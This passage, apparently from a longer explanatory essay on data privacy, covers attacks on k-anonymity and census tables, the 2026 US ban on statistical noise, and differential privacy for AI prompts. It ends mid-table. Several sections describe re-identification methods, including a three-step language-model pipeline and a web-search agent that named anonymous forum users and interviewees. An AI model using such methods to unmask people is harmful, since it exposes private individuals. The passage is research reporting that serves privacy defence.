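Suppose a hospital wants every complete row in a file of four patients to match at least one other, so k is 2. Its software blanks as few cells as possible.

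| Patient | Over 65 | Diabetes | Released row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes, blank |
| B | no | no | no, no |
| C | yes | no | yes, blank |
| D | no | no | no, no |

If A and C had both had diabetes, or if neither had, their rows would have matched already and the software would have left the answer in. The blanks therefore reveal that exactly one of the two older patients has diabetes. C knows that she doesn't, so she can conclude that A does.

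Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, this attack works against any program that coarsens values in fixed steps and never more than necessary. In one of his constructions, the attacker almost always recovers detail in three-eighths of the columns for a substantial share of the records. But he chose the data and the coarsening steps to suit the attack, and assumed that the attacker knows how such data is usually distributed. He did not test real software, and knew of no package that guarantees it never coarsens more than necessary.

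Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data*, doubt that downcoding matters much in practice. They developed an attack that needs no outside data. It targets ARX, a free program that hospitals and researchers use for k-anonymity, in a mode that coarsens some groups more than others. The attack uses ARX's choices to rule out certain exact values. On records from free clinics for uninsured people and refugees, and on a second set of hospital data, it cut the number of possible versions of some groups by an average factor of between 7 and 39,000.

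The danger is smaller than those factors suggest. In one of the researchers' examples, a group of four records has about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible versions, and dividing that by 39,000 still leaves 6 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The attack narrows down the values but does not identify anyone. ARX's developers still added a warning about it to their documentation in August 2025.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

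The US Census Bureau once assumed that tables of counts were safer than individual records. After the 2010 census, it released individual records for only a 10% sample of people, with no location more specific than an area of 100,000 residents. But it also published more than 150 billion counts, many of them for single census blocks, some of which have one resident. It protected these counts mainly by swapping some households' records between places before counting.

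*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Census Bureau later attacked its own tables. In one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the only resident appears in one table as white, in another as a man aged 25 to 29, and in a third as non-Hispanic. Together, the tables give his whole record. For a larger block, a computer treats each count as an equation and searches for a list of residents that satisfies all of them. Using 34 of the 180 sets of tables, the Bureau rebuilt a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted.

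For each rebuilt record, the Bureau then looked in a file with names for a person with the same block, sex and age, and added the record's race and ethnicity to that person's entry. It tried this with commercial data that an attacker could have bought around 2010, and with a more accurate file based on the census responses.

The first results led to a dispute about what counts as success. The Bureau had claimed to re-identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that chance alone would produce many of the matches.

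An example shows how chance could do this. Suppose a block has 100 residents, spread evenly over 80 ages and two sexes. An invented record for a woman of 30 has a 47% chance of matching a real resident. If nearly everyone on the block is white, a guess that she is white will nearly always be right too.

The Bureau had also considered Muralidhar's concern, and in early 2019 it began calculating how much two reconstructions of the same block could differ. When ages are grouped into 38 bands, only one reconstruction is possible for 70% of inhabited blocks, which are home to 97 million people. An attacker can do the same calculation to find out which records are certain.

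The Bureau replied to Ruggles and Van Riper that their match rates were inflated because they let one common type of resident match many records, whereas the Bureau used each person only once. In a second reply, it looked separately at people who were the only ones of their sex and age band on their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common answer there. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for these people. In the blocks with only one possible reconstruction, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of them with 95% accuracy.

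Chance can't explain that result. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a later critique, still objects to "randomness in putative identification", and the total of 179 million surely includes many people whose race anyone could have guessed from their neighbours'. The attack also needs good background knowledge to attach names, and only 37% of the usable commercial records agreed with a census response on the person, block, sex and age band. But in 2010 the Bureau mainly misjudged what outsiders could compute, which a list of quasi-identifiers doesn't cover. The Bureau dropped swapping as its main protection for the 2020 census.

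### Why free text has no list of identifiers

A hospital can check a table column by column for details that might identify a patient. A prompt, a letter or an interview has no columns, and almost any phrase in it can help identify the writer or speaker. Suppose a scientist tells a chatbot that she switched from studying bird calls to whale song after her doctorate. That sentence has no name, date or place, but it may fit only one person, and her university's website may mention the same switch. The details that identify someone differ from one text to the next, and they can change whenever someone publishes a new web page.

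This used to matter less, because a skilled person might need hours to connect such details. Language models have made the work cheap. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated it in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and lists the details that might identify them, such as their city, job and hobbies.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each list into an *embedding*, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer uses these to pick the 15 or 100 closest profiles out of thousands.
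3. **Reason.** A more capable model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and chooses the likeliest match.

The attack also ranks its matches by confidence, so an attacker can discard the doubtful ones. Discarding more of them raises *precision*, the share of the remaining matches that are correct. But it lowers *recall*, the share of all targets that the attacker matches correctly.

To measure both, the researchers needed people whose identities or accounts they already knew. They built three datasets:

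- **Forum and LinkedIn profiles.** They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The attack had to find the right account among about 89,000.
- **Film discussions.** They took 9,781 people who discussed films both in the main film forum on Reddit, a discussion site, and in smaller ones. The attack saw only the films, opinions and dates, and had to match each person's two sets of posts.
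- **Earlier and later comments.** They split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart. The attack had to find each person's later comments among 10,000 profiles.

For comparison, they adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method to each dataset.

| Dataset | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum and LinkedIn profiles | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
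| Film discussions | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier and later comments | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The paper's figure of up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost nothing for the older method, is therefore a best case. The comparison also slightly overstates the new attack's advantage, because the older method can't read text. In the test on earlier and later comments, for example, it used only the names of the forums where each person had posted. Recall also depended heavily on how much people had written. In the film test, it was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

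A larger pool of forum accounts gave only modest protection. When the researchers increased it from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. They extrapolate that recall would be about 45% with a million accounts.

In all these tests, the right profile was among the candidates. A real attacker often can't know whether the target has a second account. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of the attack would still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile because, to reach that precision, the attack could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million of the targets without a match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such targets. Even if the attack made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, in which case fewer than 2% of the names it gave would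 be right.

### Naming forum users and interview participants

The researchers also tested whether an AI agent with web search could name people outright. They gave it summaries of 338 Hacker News users' posts, again without direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful about what they posted than someone with a reason to hide.

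Tests on interviews are closer to the problem facing a hospital or an AI company that wants to share text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about how they use AI, 125 of them with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they had no list of participants to check against.

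Lermen and colleagues write that neither k-anonymity nor differential privacy accounts for attacks by language models. This is true of k-anonymity, which only works on data with columns to coarsen. A differentially private result does limit what any attack, including one by a language model, can learn from one person's data. But an interview transcript is not differentially private, and adding enough noise to make it so would leave little worth reading.

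### How many people are really at risk

People who think the danger is overstated can point out that most of the high success rates come from targets chosen because they were easy to find. Two studies instead tested attacks on all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts, and found 43 matches (3.4%). *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 (4.2%). In both studies, more than 95% of the participants remained unidentified, even though the attackers could search the whole web.

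Attackers also often lack the data they need. Many people have never reviewed a film online or described their work on a public page, and the German hospital letters contained little an attacker could use even before they were protected. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. On average, models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's research is usually easy to find online and may be unique, whereas an actor shares each film with a large cast.

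These are good reasons not to apply Lermen and colleagues' 67% to the general public. But an average of 3.4% still means 43 people, and a US expert who had to certify that the risk was "very small" could hardly do so. The average also hides the risk to people with unusual careers or illnesses, who may have the most to lose.

The argument that attacks take too much effort is weaker than it used to be. Cohen had to search LinkedIn by hand, but at Lermen and colleagues' prices, an attempt on all 1,250 interviews would cost at most $5,000. A third-party model may not even need to search. Without web access, three open-weight models included the right name in their answers for 15–28% of Wen and Li's interviews, so when a user sends text to such a model, it already has some of the background knowledge from its training.

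A forecast also has to allow for later tools. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, found the right name in 42% of the same 143 interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, did so in 95%. An expert who had tested the interviews against the older model would have badly underestimated how many the newer one could identify. Neither figure applies to interviews in general, because Wen and Li had picked interviews that at least one model could identify.

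### A test that could settle it

The studies so far have lacked either typical people or a reliable way to check the matches. The Hacker News users and the people behind Wen and Li's interviews had made their identities public. Anthropic's participants were more typical, but the outside researchers could not be sure which of their matches were right.

A better test would take a random sample of people, with their consent, from data that an organisation wants to share. An independent referee would keep the list of names. The specialists who protect the data would first write down what they expect attackers to know and how many people they expect attackers to identify. Attackers would then try to identify the people in the sample, using web search, commercial data and the best available models. The referee would count wrong names as well as right ones, because a false match can also harm someone.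 Measuring a success rate of about 1% to within 0.3 percentage points would take roughly 4,200 people.

The referee could repeat the test on the same data each year to find out how quickly the forecasts go out of date. If the specialists' estimates proved accurate, even for people with unusual lives, data holders would have good reason to rely on them. If attackers regularly did better than the specialists expected, data holders would have to use protections that don't depend on a forecast or keep the data to themselves.

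## Should privacy be paid for in noise or in lost detail?

Official statisticians have had to choose between protections that depend on a forecast of what an attacker will know and one that doesn't. After the US Census Bureau rebuilt individual records from its own 2010 tables, it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise and told the Bureau to publish less detail instead. Noise makes published numbers slightly wrong, while coarsening and suppression, the tools of k-anonymity, remove detail that somebody may need.

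### How the 2020 census added noise

The Bureau's program, TopDown, works through six geographic levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts (around 4,000 people each), block groups and blocks. At each level, it counts residents by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and voting age. It then adds noise to each count from a bell curve centered on zero, so the noise is as likely to raise the count as to lower it.

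Some of the noisy counts are negative, and the county counts don't add up to their state's total. TopDown therefore replaces the noisy counts with the closest non-negative whole numbers that add up correctly. It calculates the national figures first, divides them among the states, then divides each state's figures among its counties, and so on down to the blocks. The states' total populations get no noise because they determine how many seats each state has in Congress.

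Suppose TopDown has set the total for a county at 100 people, and the county has two towns whose real populations are 97 and 3. The noisy counts for the towns are 98 and −4, which add up to 94. Adding three to each gives 101 and −1, but a town can't have −1 residents, so the program publishes 100 and 0. This correction uses only noisy counts and totals already fixed, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But the rule against negative numbers tends to raise the smallest counts and lower the larger ones, and this error doesn't average out to zero.

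The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census*, a handbook for users, covers the census's privacy budget in an appendix. For the tables that states use to draw voting districts, ε was 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing, or 19.61 in total, with δ at one in ten billion. The Bureau divided this budget unevenly. For the tables on people, about 35% went to the state level and 31% to block groups, but only 4% to single blocks, which therefore got the most noise. Later tables from the same census added to the total budget.

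The errors are tiny for large places. When the Bureau ran its final settings on the 2010 census, the average error in a county's population was about two people, in an average county of about 100,000. On a block with 50 residents, an error of several people is routine. The Bureau aimed to get the share of the largest racial or ethnic group right to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time, but only in places with at least 500 people.

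Swanson and Cossman called the errors in Mississippi's census block data "substantial". They used trial versions of the data from 2020 and 2021, before the Census Bureau raised ε for the final release, so their results overstate the errors in the published census. Overall, the 2020 method was about as accurate as the swapping it replaced. Its errors were generally no larger than those from missing people or counting them twice, except in places with few residents.

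Some of the errors are easy to spot. The demographer William O'Hare found more than 160,000 blocks in the 2020 data that had children but no adults. *Consistency and Privacy for the 2020 Census* (2022), a report by the JASON group of scientific advisers to the US government, warns that noise can make tables inconsistent with one another. Swapping had caused errors too, but the Bureau never said how many households it swapped, and the results looked like ordinary counts. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that people were angry in large part because the new errors were visible. He says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the Bureau's own reconstruction attack.

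### What the order bans

The order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), distinguishes three ways to protect people in published statistics:

| Method | Definition in the order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | preferred for every product |
| Suppression | redacting certain values | last resort, if the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usability |
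| Noise infusion | changing a dataset by adding random values to some entries | banned |

The order applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes figures such as gross domestic product. It covers new products, so the 2020 census tables stay as they are. The order also defers to existing law, including the statute that forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a person's or business's answers can be identified, so the Census Bureau must still comply with that statute but has fewer ways to do so.

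The ban covers much more than differential privacy. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarises what Bureau leaders told a statistics conference in August. The leaders read the order as also banning swapping, which the Bureau had used since 1990, and most use of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). They still allow methods that involve chance but leave the underlying records intact, such as probabilistic rounding. For example, a count of 13 might have a 70% chance of being rounded to 10 and a 30% chance of being rounded to 20.

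Accuracy does not seem to require this distinction. Probabilistic rounding also changes published numbers at random, and TopDown also leaves the Bureau's original records intact, because it adds noise to the tables. Probabilistic rounding also gives less protection than TopDown. A true count of 0 stays 0, so anyone who sees a 10 knows that at least one person is in the group.

### The case for exact numbers

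The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* argues that noise raised concerns about whether the Bureau's statistics were accurate and trustworthy, and that accuracy should now come first. The Bureau's leaders said in August that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users. They described the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality as a policy choice.

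Part of this is convincing. Supporters of k-anonymity also value it because the published values remain true, and a town official shouldn't need to understand probability to read a census table. A census block with children but no adults looks like a mistake even to someone who knows about the noise, and people who distrust a census may not answer the next one. The agencies have also been too cautious at times. Nathan Goldschlag, who worked at the Census Bureau for nearly 17 years and opposes the ban, writes in *A new threat to economic data*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, that statistical agencies often choose to limit what they release. In 2022 the Bureau planned to round wages and hide more locations in a major survey of workers, but dropped the plan when users objected.

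But there is little evidence that noise has damaged trust. Jarosz and colleagues report that Bureau leaders supported the change with anecdotes but no solid research. A Commerce Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence, but did not reply when asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

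The argument from accuracy also depends on the Bureau still publishing the number a user wants. If it replaces a village's noisy population with an exact figure for the surrounding region, the published table has no error, but the village has to guess its own population. That guess may be much further off than the noisy count.

### Five totals that expose four firms

Coarsened numbers can also leak. Goldschlag gives the example of a small county with two breweries. If the Bureau publishes the exact number of brewery workers, either owner can subtract their own staff to learn how many people the other employs. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post co-signed by other leading researchers, extends the example to a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler are publicly owned.

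Figures for brewing in one town would expose a single firm, so the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms. Suppose the breweries in North Bend and South Bend employ 40 and 25 people, and the bottlers employ 12 and 18. The second column below gives the exact totals, and the third gives the totals with a form of noise that the Bureau used in its statistics on local businesses.

| Published total | Exact | With noise |
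|---|---|---|
| Beer-related firms in North Bend | 52 | 54 |
| Beer-related firms in South Bend | 43 | 42 |
| Both breweries | 65 | 66 |
| Both bottlers | 30 | 30 |
| Both publicly owned firms | 58 | 62 |

A reader with no inside knowledge can work out every firm's size from the exact totals. The two breweries together employ 65 people, and the two South Bend firms employ 43. South Bend's brewery is in both totals, so subtracting one from the other shows that the North Bend brewery employs 22 more people than the South Bend bottler. Those two firms are the publicly owned ones, which together employ 58 people, so they must employ 40 and 18 respectively. The sizes of the other two firms follow by subtraction.

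Avoiding totals for two firms isn't enough, because totals for larger groups also leak if enough of them overlap, as the attacks of Dinur and Nissim showed. The agency could use software to check whether its totals reveal any one firm's figure, and withhold some if they do. This check would catch leaks from overlapping totals, but miss any that depended on another publisher's figures or on what the firms know about each other.

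To produce the noisy totals, the Bureau would first multiply each firm's workforce by a separate random factor. Suppose the factors were 1.08 for the North Bend brewery, 0.92 for the South Bend brewery, 0.92 for the North Bend bottler and 1.06 for the South Bend bottler. The workforces would become about 43, 23, 11 and 19. The reader can do the same subtraction as before, but would conclude that the North Bend brewery employs 43 people.

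The reader still learns roughly how big the brewery is. This noise has no ε, and differential privacy would suit the example poorly because, with a firm as the privacy unit, the noise would have to be large enough to hide the largest employer the county could have. That much noise would make totals of this size useless. Noise is much better here at blurring each firm's exact figure than at hiding that the firm exists.

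### A group of 3 and a group of 3,000

The two approaches are easier to compare using counts of people. Suppose a statistical office wants to publish how many residents of each town have a certain illness. A small town has 3 cases and a large one has 3,000.

| Method | True count 3 | True count 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at ε = 0.5 | between −3 and 9 in 95% of cases | between 2,994 and 3,006 in 95% of cases |
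| Withholding counts below 10 | no figure | 3,000 |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 0 | 3,000 |

None of these is much use for the small town. For the large town, an error of 6 hardly matters, and the noise protects each patient as much as it does in the small town. The exact methods give them no such protection. If the only change between two yearly releases is that a family moves in, and the count rises to 3,001, a neighbour learns that someone in that family has the illness.

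The threshold also fails if readers can work out the withheld number from a published total. Suppose these are the only two towns in their county, and the office publishes an exact county count of 3,003. Anyone can subtract the large town's 3,000 to get the 3 it withheld. To prevent that, the office also has to withhold either the large town's figure or the county's, though neither would be dangerous alone.

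Rounding and noise can be about equally accurate for a single count. If counts are spread evenly between multiples of 10, the typical error is 2.9 from rounding to the nearest 10 and 2.8 from noise at ε = 0.5. But rounding can be much less accurate when someone adds up many small counts. In a region of 100 small towns with 3 patients each, the rounded counts add up to 0. The noisy counts will usually add up to between 245 and 355, close to the true total of 300, because their errors largely cancel.

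Instead of noisy counts for each town, the office could publish an exact total for the whole region. This coarsening is better for users who want the groups the office has chosen, but noisy counts let a researcher combine towns in ways the office didn't expect, such as grouping all those downstream of a factory.

### What happens to the next census

The effects of the ban will appear gradually. In August the Bureau postponed the one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of subjects such as income, housing and health insurance, and later scheduled them for 29 October (Census Bureau, 2026). The main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, so smaller places depend on figures that pool five years of answers. The figures for 2021 to 2025 will include four years protected under the old rules and one under the new ones. The first five-year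 figures without any noise will cover 2025 to 2029.

The Bureau plans to publish trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau will base them on a simulated census file, so outsiders will be able to compare the protected tables with the unprotected ones. This would allow a much better test of coarsening than the current argument, if the Bureau also publishes a differentially private version of the same tables.

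Small places have the most to lose. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants each, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users. Bureau leaders told the August conference that the last redistricting tables without noise date from 1980. Those tables had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and figures for blocks only in some areas. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR he was "pretty sure" most political mapmakers would find heavily coarsened tables unusable.

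Accounts of the August conference differ on how much data will be lost. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports from attendees' notes that the Bureau would withdraw entire datasets. The Data Foundation's *Understanding the Department of Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance Order 216-26* reports that the Bureau would not discontinue any products. A survey can continue but lose most of its local tables, so the number of products may be a poor measure of the loss. Researchers may be able to use the full records at secure government centres, but a rural council is unlikely to have the staff for that.

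Dwork and her co-signers also object that the order serves a political interest and bypassed legally required procedures. They cite the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, which complained that nobody could determine individuals' citizenship from the census while it used differential privacy. Bureau officials deny any political aim, and Jarosz and colleagues note that orders of this type don't normally require public consultation. If identifying noncitizens is a goal, it conflicts with the confidentiality law that the order claims to respect. Whatever the motive, the trial tables could help show whether coarsening can protect people well enough.

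The main lawsuits concern the 2020 census, not the order. Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the use of differential privacy in redistricting tables, failed to get a court to block it and dropped the case. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued in 2025 to have the 2020 results thrown out. Courts dismissed that suit and a second version of it, and in August 2026 the group asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. Its claim that noise shifted seats in Congress between states is wrong, because the state totals had no noise.

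Congress could pass a law overturning the order, but the president could veto it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned the reasons for the order and the lack of expert advice, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*. A new Congress takes office in January 2027. Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026) describes how Congress could instead attach conditions to the Bureau's funding, which a president could avoid only by vetoing a whole spending bill. A new president could also revoke the order in 2029, but by then the Bureau would have spent years designing the 2030 census without noise.

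### How large is ε in practice?

Critics of differential privacy can point out that the census tables used a very weak version of it. Other organisations' published values look smaller, but mostly because they cover less of a person's data:

| Release | What ε covers | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reports on people's movements in the COVID-19 pandemic | one user's data for one day | 2.64 |
| Apple's statistics on popular emoji | one user's contribution for one day | 4 |
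| Israel's file of births in 2014 | the record of one birth | 9.98 |
| US redistricting tables, 2020 | one person's census answers | 17.14 |

A Google user who carried a phone every day for 30 days could have had a total ε of up to 79. Apple's figure covers noise that the phone adds before Apple receives any data, while the census figure applies to a system in which the Bureau holds everyone's exact answers. The four numbers can't be ranked without these details.

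In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice on such comparisons in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226). NIST sets no maximum for ε. It describes a pyramid in which the guarantee at the top, made up of ε and the privacy unit, depends on the layers below. The middle layers include whether the algorithm is correct and whom people have to trust with their exact data. The lowest include ordinary security and decisions about what to collect.

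An organisation that reports an ε should at least also report its δ, its privacy unit, the period covered and who adds the noise. In 2019 Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public register of such choices, so that organisations could learn from one another and outsiders could criticise unusually high values of ε. NIST's approach makes it harder to hide a weak guarantee behind the name "differential privacy", but still lets each organisation decide how weak a guarantee is acceptable.

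*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) compares the main ways to measure disclosure risk and finds that none has every desirable property. It recommends the comparison behind differential privacy for statistical agencies, if they can implement it effectively. That is especially difficult for surveys that weight some answers more than others, such as the American Community Survey.

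### Does a large ε promise anything?

At ε = 17.14, the basic formula allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of about 28 million, so a suspicion of one in a million could become a probability of 97%. On this reading, the Bureau accepted visible errors in exchange for a guarantee of almost no protection.

But ε describes the most revealing results the noise could produce, except those rare enough for δ to cover. With δ at one in ten billion, an attacker would need extraordinary luck to get near that factor. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from what the noise does on average. Suppose an attacker has to tell from the published tables whether they include Mary's real answers or somebody else's in their place. The attacker can raise a false alarm by deciding that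 Mary's answers are there when they are not, or miss them when they are. Let f(α) be the lowest possible rate of misses when the rate of false alarms is α.

Kulynych and colleagues prove that the same function limits attempts to identify Mary's record, infer a fact about her or reconstruct her data. If an attack would succeed with probability b without her real answers, then with them

Pr(success) ≤ 1 − f(b)

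For bell-curve noise, this becomes

Pr(success) ≤ Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(b) + μ)

Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability, and μ measures how far one person's answers can move the results relative to the noise. For the 2020 tables on people, the Bureau's noise gives a μ of about 2.26.

| Chance of success without Mary's answers | Limit from ε = 17.14 | Limit from the noise itself |
|---|---|---|
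| 0.1% | over 99.999% | 20% |
| 1% | over 99.999% | 47% |
| 10% | over 99.999% | 84% |

The right-hand limits are also guarantees, and hold however clever the attack is. They come from the same noise, so the Bureau could have reported them without changing any tables. They can also help choose how much noise to add before publication. Kulynych and colleagues found that using their formula instead of earlier ones could reduce the noise by 20% at the same level of risk. In one test, this made a text classifier more accurate by over 15 percentage points.

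Still, a guarantee that allows a rise from 1% to 47% is not strong. The limits in the table are for an attacker who already knows the census answers of everyone else in the country. An attacker who knew the answers of everyone else on Mary's block, but little about the surrounding area, would have to rely mainly on the block tables, which got only 4% of the budget. By the same formula, those tables alone could raise a 1% chance of success to about 3%. Other tables would help somewhat, but this attacker would probably do far worse than the national figures allow.

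The Bureau's own tests support this. Differential privacy stopped the attack that had worked on the 2010 tables, which is partly why the Bureau chose it. Differential privacy with a large ε can therefore protect people well in practice, and critics who treat an ε of 17.14 as no protection are wrong. But the more the Bureau relies on what attackers don't know, or on an attack that failed, the more it depends on predicting what attackers can do, which differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

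## Can a single prompt be protected before it is sent?

Statisticians can add noise to a census because the errors in many small counts largely cancel out when the counts are added together. A prompt usually concerns one person, so nothing cancels the error, and the noise directly affects the answer.

### Why full protection ruins a prompt

The strictest option is local differential privacy with the whole prompt as the private value. Any two prompts must then lead to almost the same range of messages. Suppose users' questions fall into 100 unrelated subjects, such as rashes, tax and divorce, and an answer on one subject is no use for another. A message about rashes can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely after a question about rashes as after a question about tax. The same goes for every other subject, and the probabilities of the 100 subjects after a question about tax can't add up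 to more than 1. Averaged over the subjects, the chance that a message is on the right one is therefore at most

e<sup>ε</sup> / 100

At ε = 1, the chance of getting the subject right is 2.7%. Raising it to 90% requires an ε of at least 4.5. If there are a million possible questions, a 90% chance of getting the exact question right requires an ε of at least 13.7, which lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of 900,000.

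Better software can't remove this limit, because it follows from the definition. Developers have therefore settled for weaker protection. Some protect only names and numbers, some hide the real request among decoys, and some use a small model on the user's device to select what to leave out.

### Hiding an age of 50

*Metric differential privacy*, which Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and others proposed in 2013, gives more protection to values that are close together. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two possible values, such as the difference between two ages in years. A procedure M must satisfy, for every pair of values and every set S of outputs,

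Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε × d(x, x′)</sup> × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

This suits facts that are harmless when vague. Many people would mind less if a company knew they were middle-aged than if it knew their exact age, and a rough age is often enough for a useful answer.

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, in *Prϵϵmpt*, apply the idea to ages and other figures in prompts. Their program, Preempt, runs on the user's own device, and they presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) give the formula in an earlier preprint of *Prϵϵmpt*. If the true value is x, the program sends the value i with probability

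e<sup>−ε|x − i|/2</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>−ε|x − j|/2</sup>

where j runs over all the values allowed, which for ages were 10 to 99.

Suppose a user is 50 and ε is 0.5. The numerator is 1 for the true age and shrinks by a factor of 1.28 with each year of error. The denominator is about 8.04, so the program sends the true age with probability 1/8.04, or 12.4%. It sends an age within 3 years of the truth 59% of the time and within 10 years 93% of the time.

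The next table compares how much more likely one age can be than another to produce the same output.

| Ages | Limit in the definition | Most this formula reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 51 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| 50 and 60 | 148 | 12 |
| 50 and 70 | 22,026 (e<sup>10</sup>) | 148 (e<sup>5</sup>) |

The formula protects the user more than the definition requires because it halves ε. The halving allows for changes in the denominator, which hardly varies except near the ends of the age range. Even so, a provider that thought the user equally likely to be 50 or 70 could become 99.3% sure which after receiving one number. If the choice were between 50 and 51, its confidence could rise only from 50% to 56%.

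The unit of distance matters as much as ε. If the distance is in dollars and ε is still 0.5, the program will send a salary of $60,000 as a figure within $10 of the truth 93% of the time, which protects almost nothing. To make salaries up to $10,000 apart as hard to distinguish as they are under ordinary differential privacy at ε = 1, a user would have to set ε to 0.0001, and the average error would be about $20,000.

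### What Preempt does to a prompt

When a user registers, Preempt creates a secret key for her and she chooses ε. It then handles each prompt in four steps:

1. **Tag.** A language model on the device marks names, account numbers, ages and other sensitive items, and labels each with its type.
2. **Encrypt.** Preempt encrypts items whose exact value shouldn't affect the answer, such as names and phone numbers. It uses *format-preserving encryption*, which turns a value into another of the same form, so a nine-digit social security number becomes a different nine-digit number. For names, the program keeps numbered lists of 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, encrypts the six digits that give a name's place in the lists, and looks up the name at the new place.
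3. **Add noise.** Preempt adds noise to ages and other figures that the model may have to calculate with, and divides ε equally among them.
4. **Restore.** When the reply arrives, Preempt tags it and decrypts the names and numbers. It can't remove the noise, because it keeps no record of the true figures.

Here is how an invented prompt might fare:

| Detail | In the prompt | Sent to the provider | In the restored reply |
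|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Keller | Paula Brandt | Maria Keller |
| Account number | 4417-0926 | 8853-1740 | 4417-0926 |
| Age | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Reason for writing | debts since her cancer treatment | debts since her cancer treatment | debts since her cancer treatment |

Keeping the format helps the provider's model. GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions about finding a fact in a text when the items had been replaced using format-preserving encryption. It got 71% right when ordinary encryption had replaced the items with random strings, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as an eight-digit ZIP code.

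Dividing ε can also make a prompt inconsistent. If Maria states her age twice and her year of birth once, each figure gets a third of ε, and the three noisy results will probably contradict one another. She can avoid this by telling Preempt how the figures are related. Preempt then adds noise to the age once, with the full ε, and calculates the year of birth from the result.

Some tasks hardly suffer. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 20 questions that compared amounts, such as which of two credit cards had the higher balance, and it got them all right. Arithmetic is harder. For a test with questions about company accounts, they added noise to every figure except years and measured how far GPT-4o's answers were from the correct ones:

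| ε | Best quarter of answers within | Median error | Worst quarter off by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
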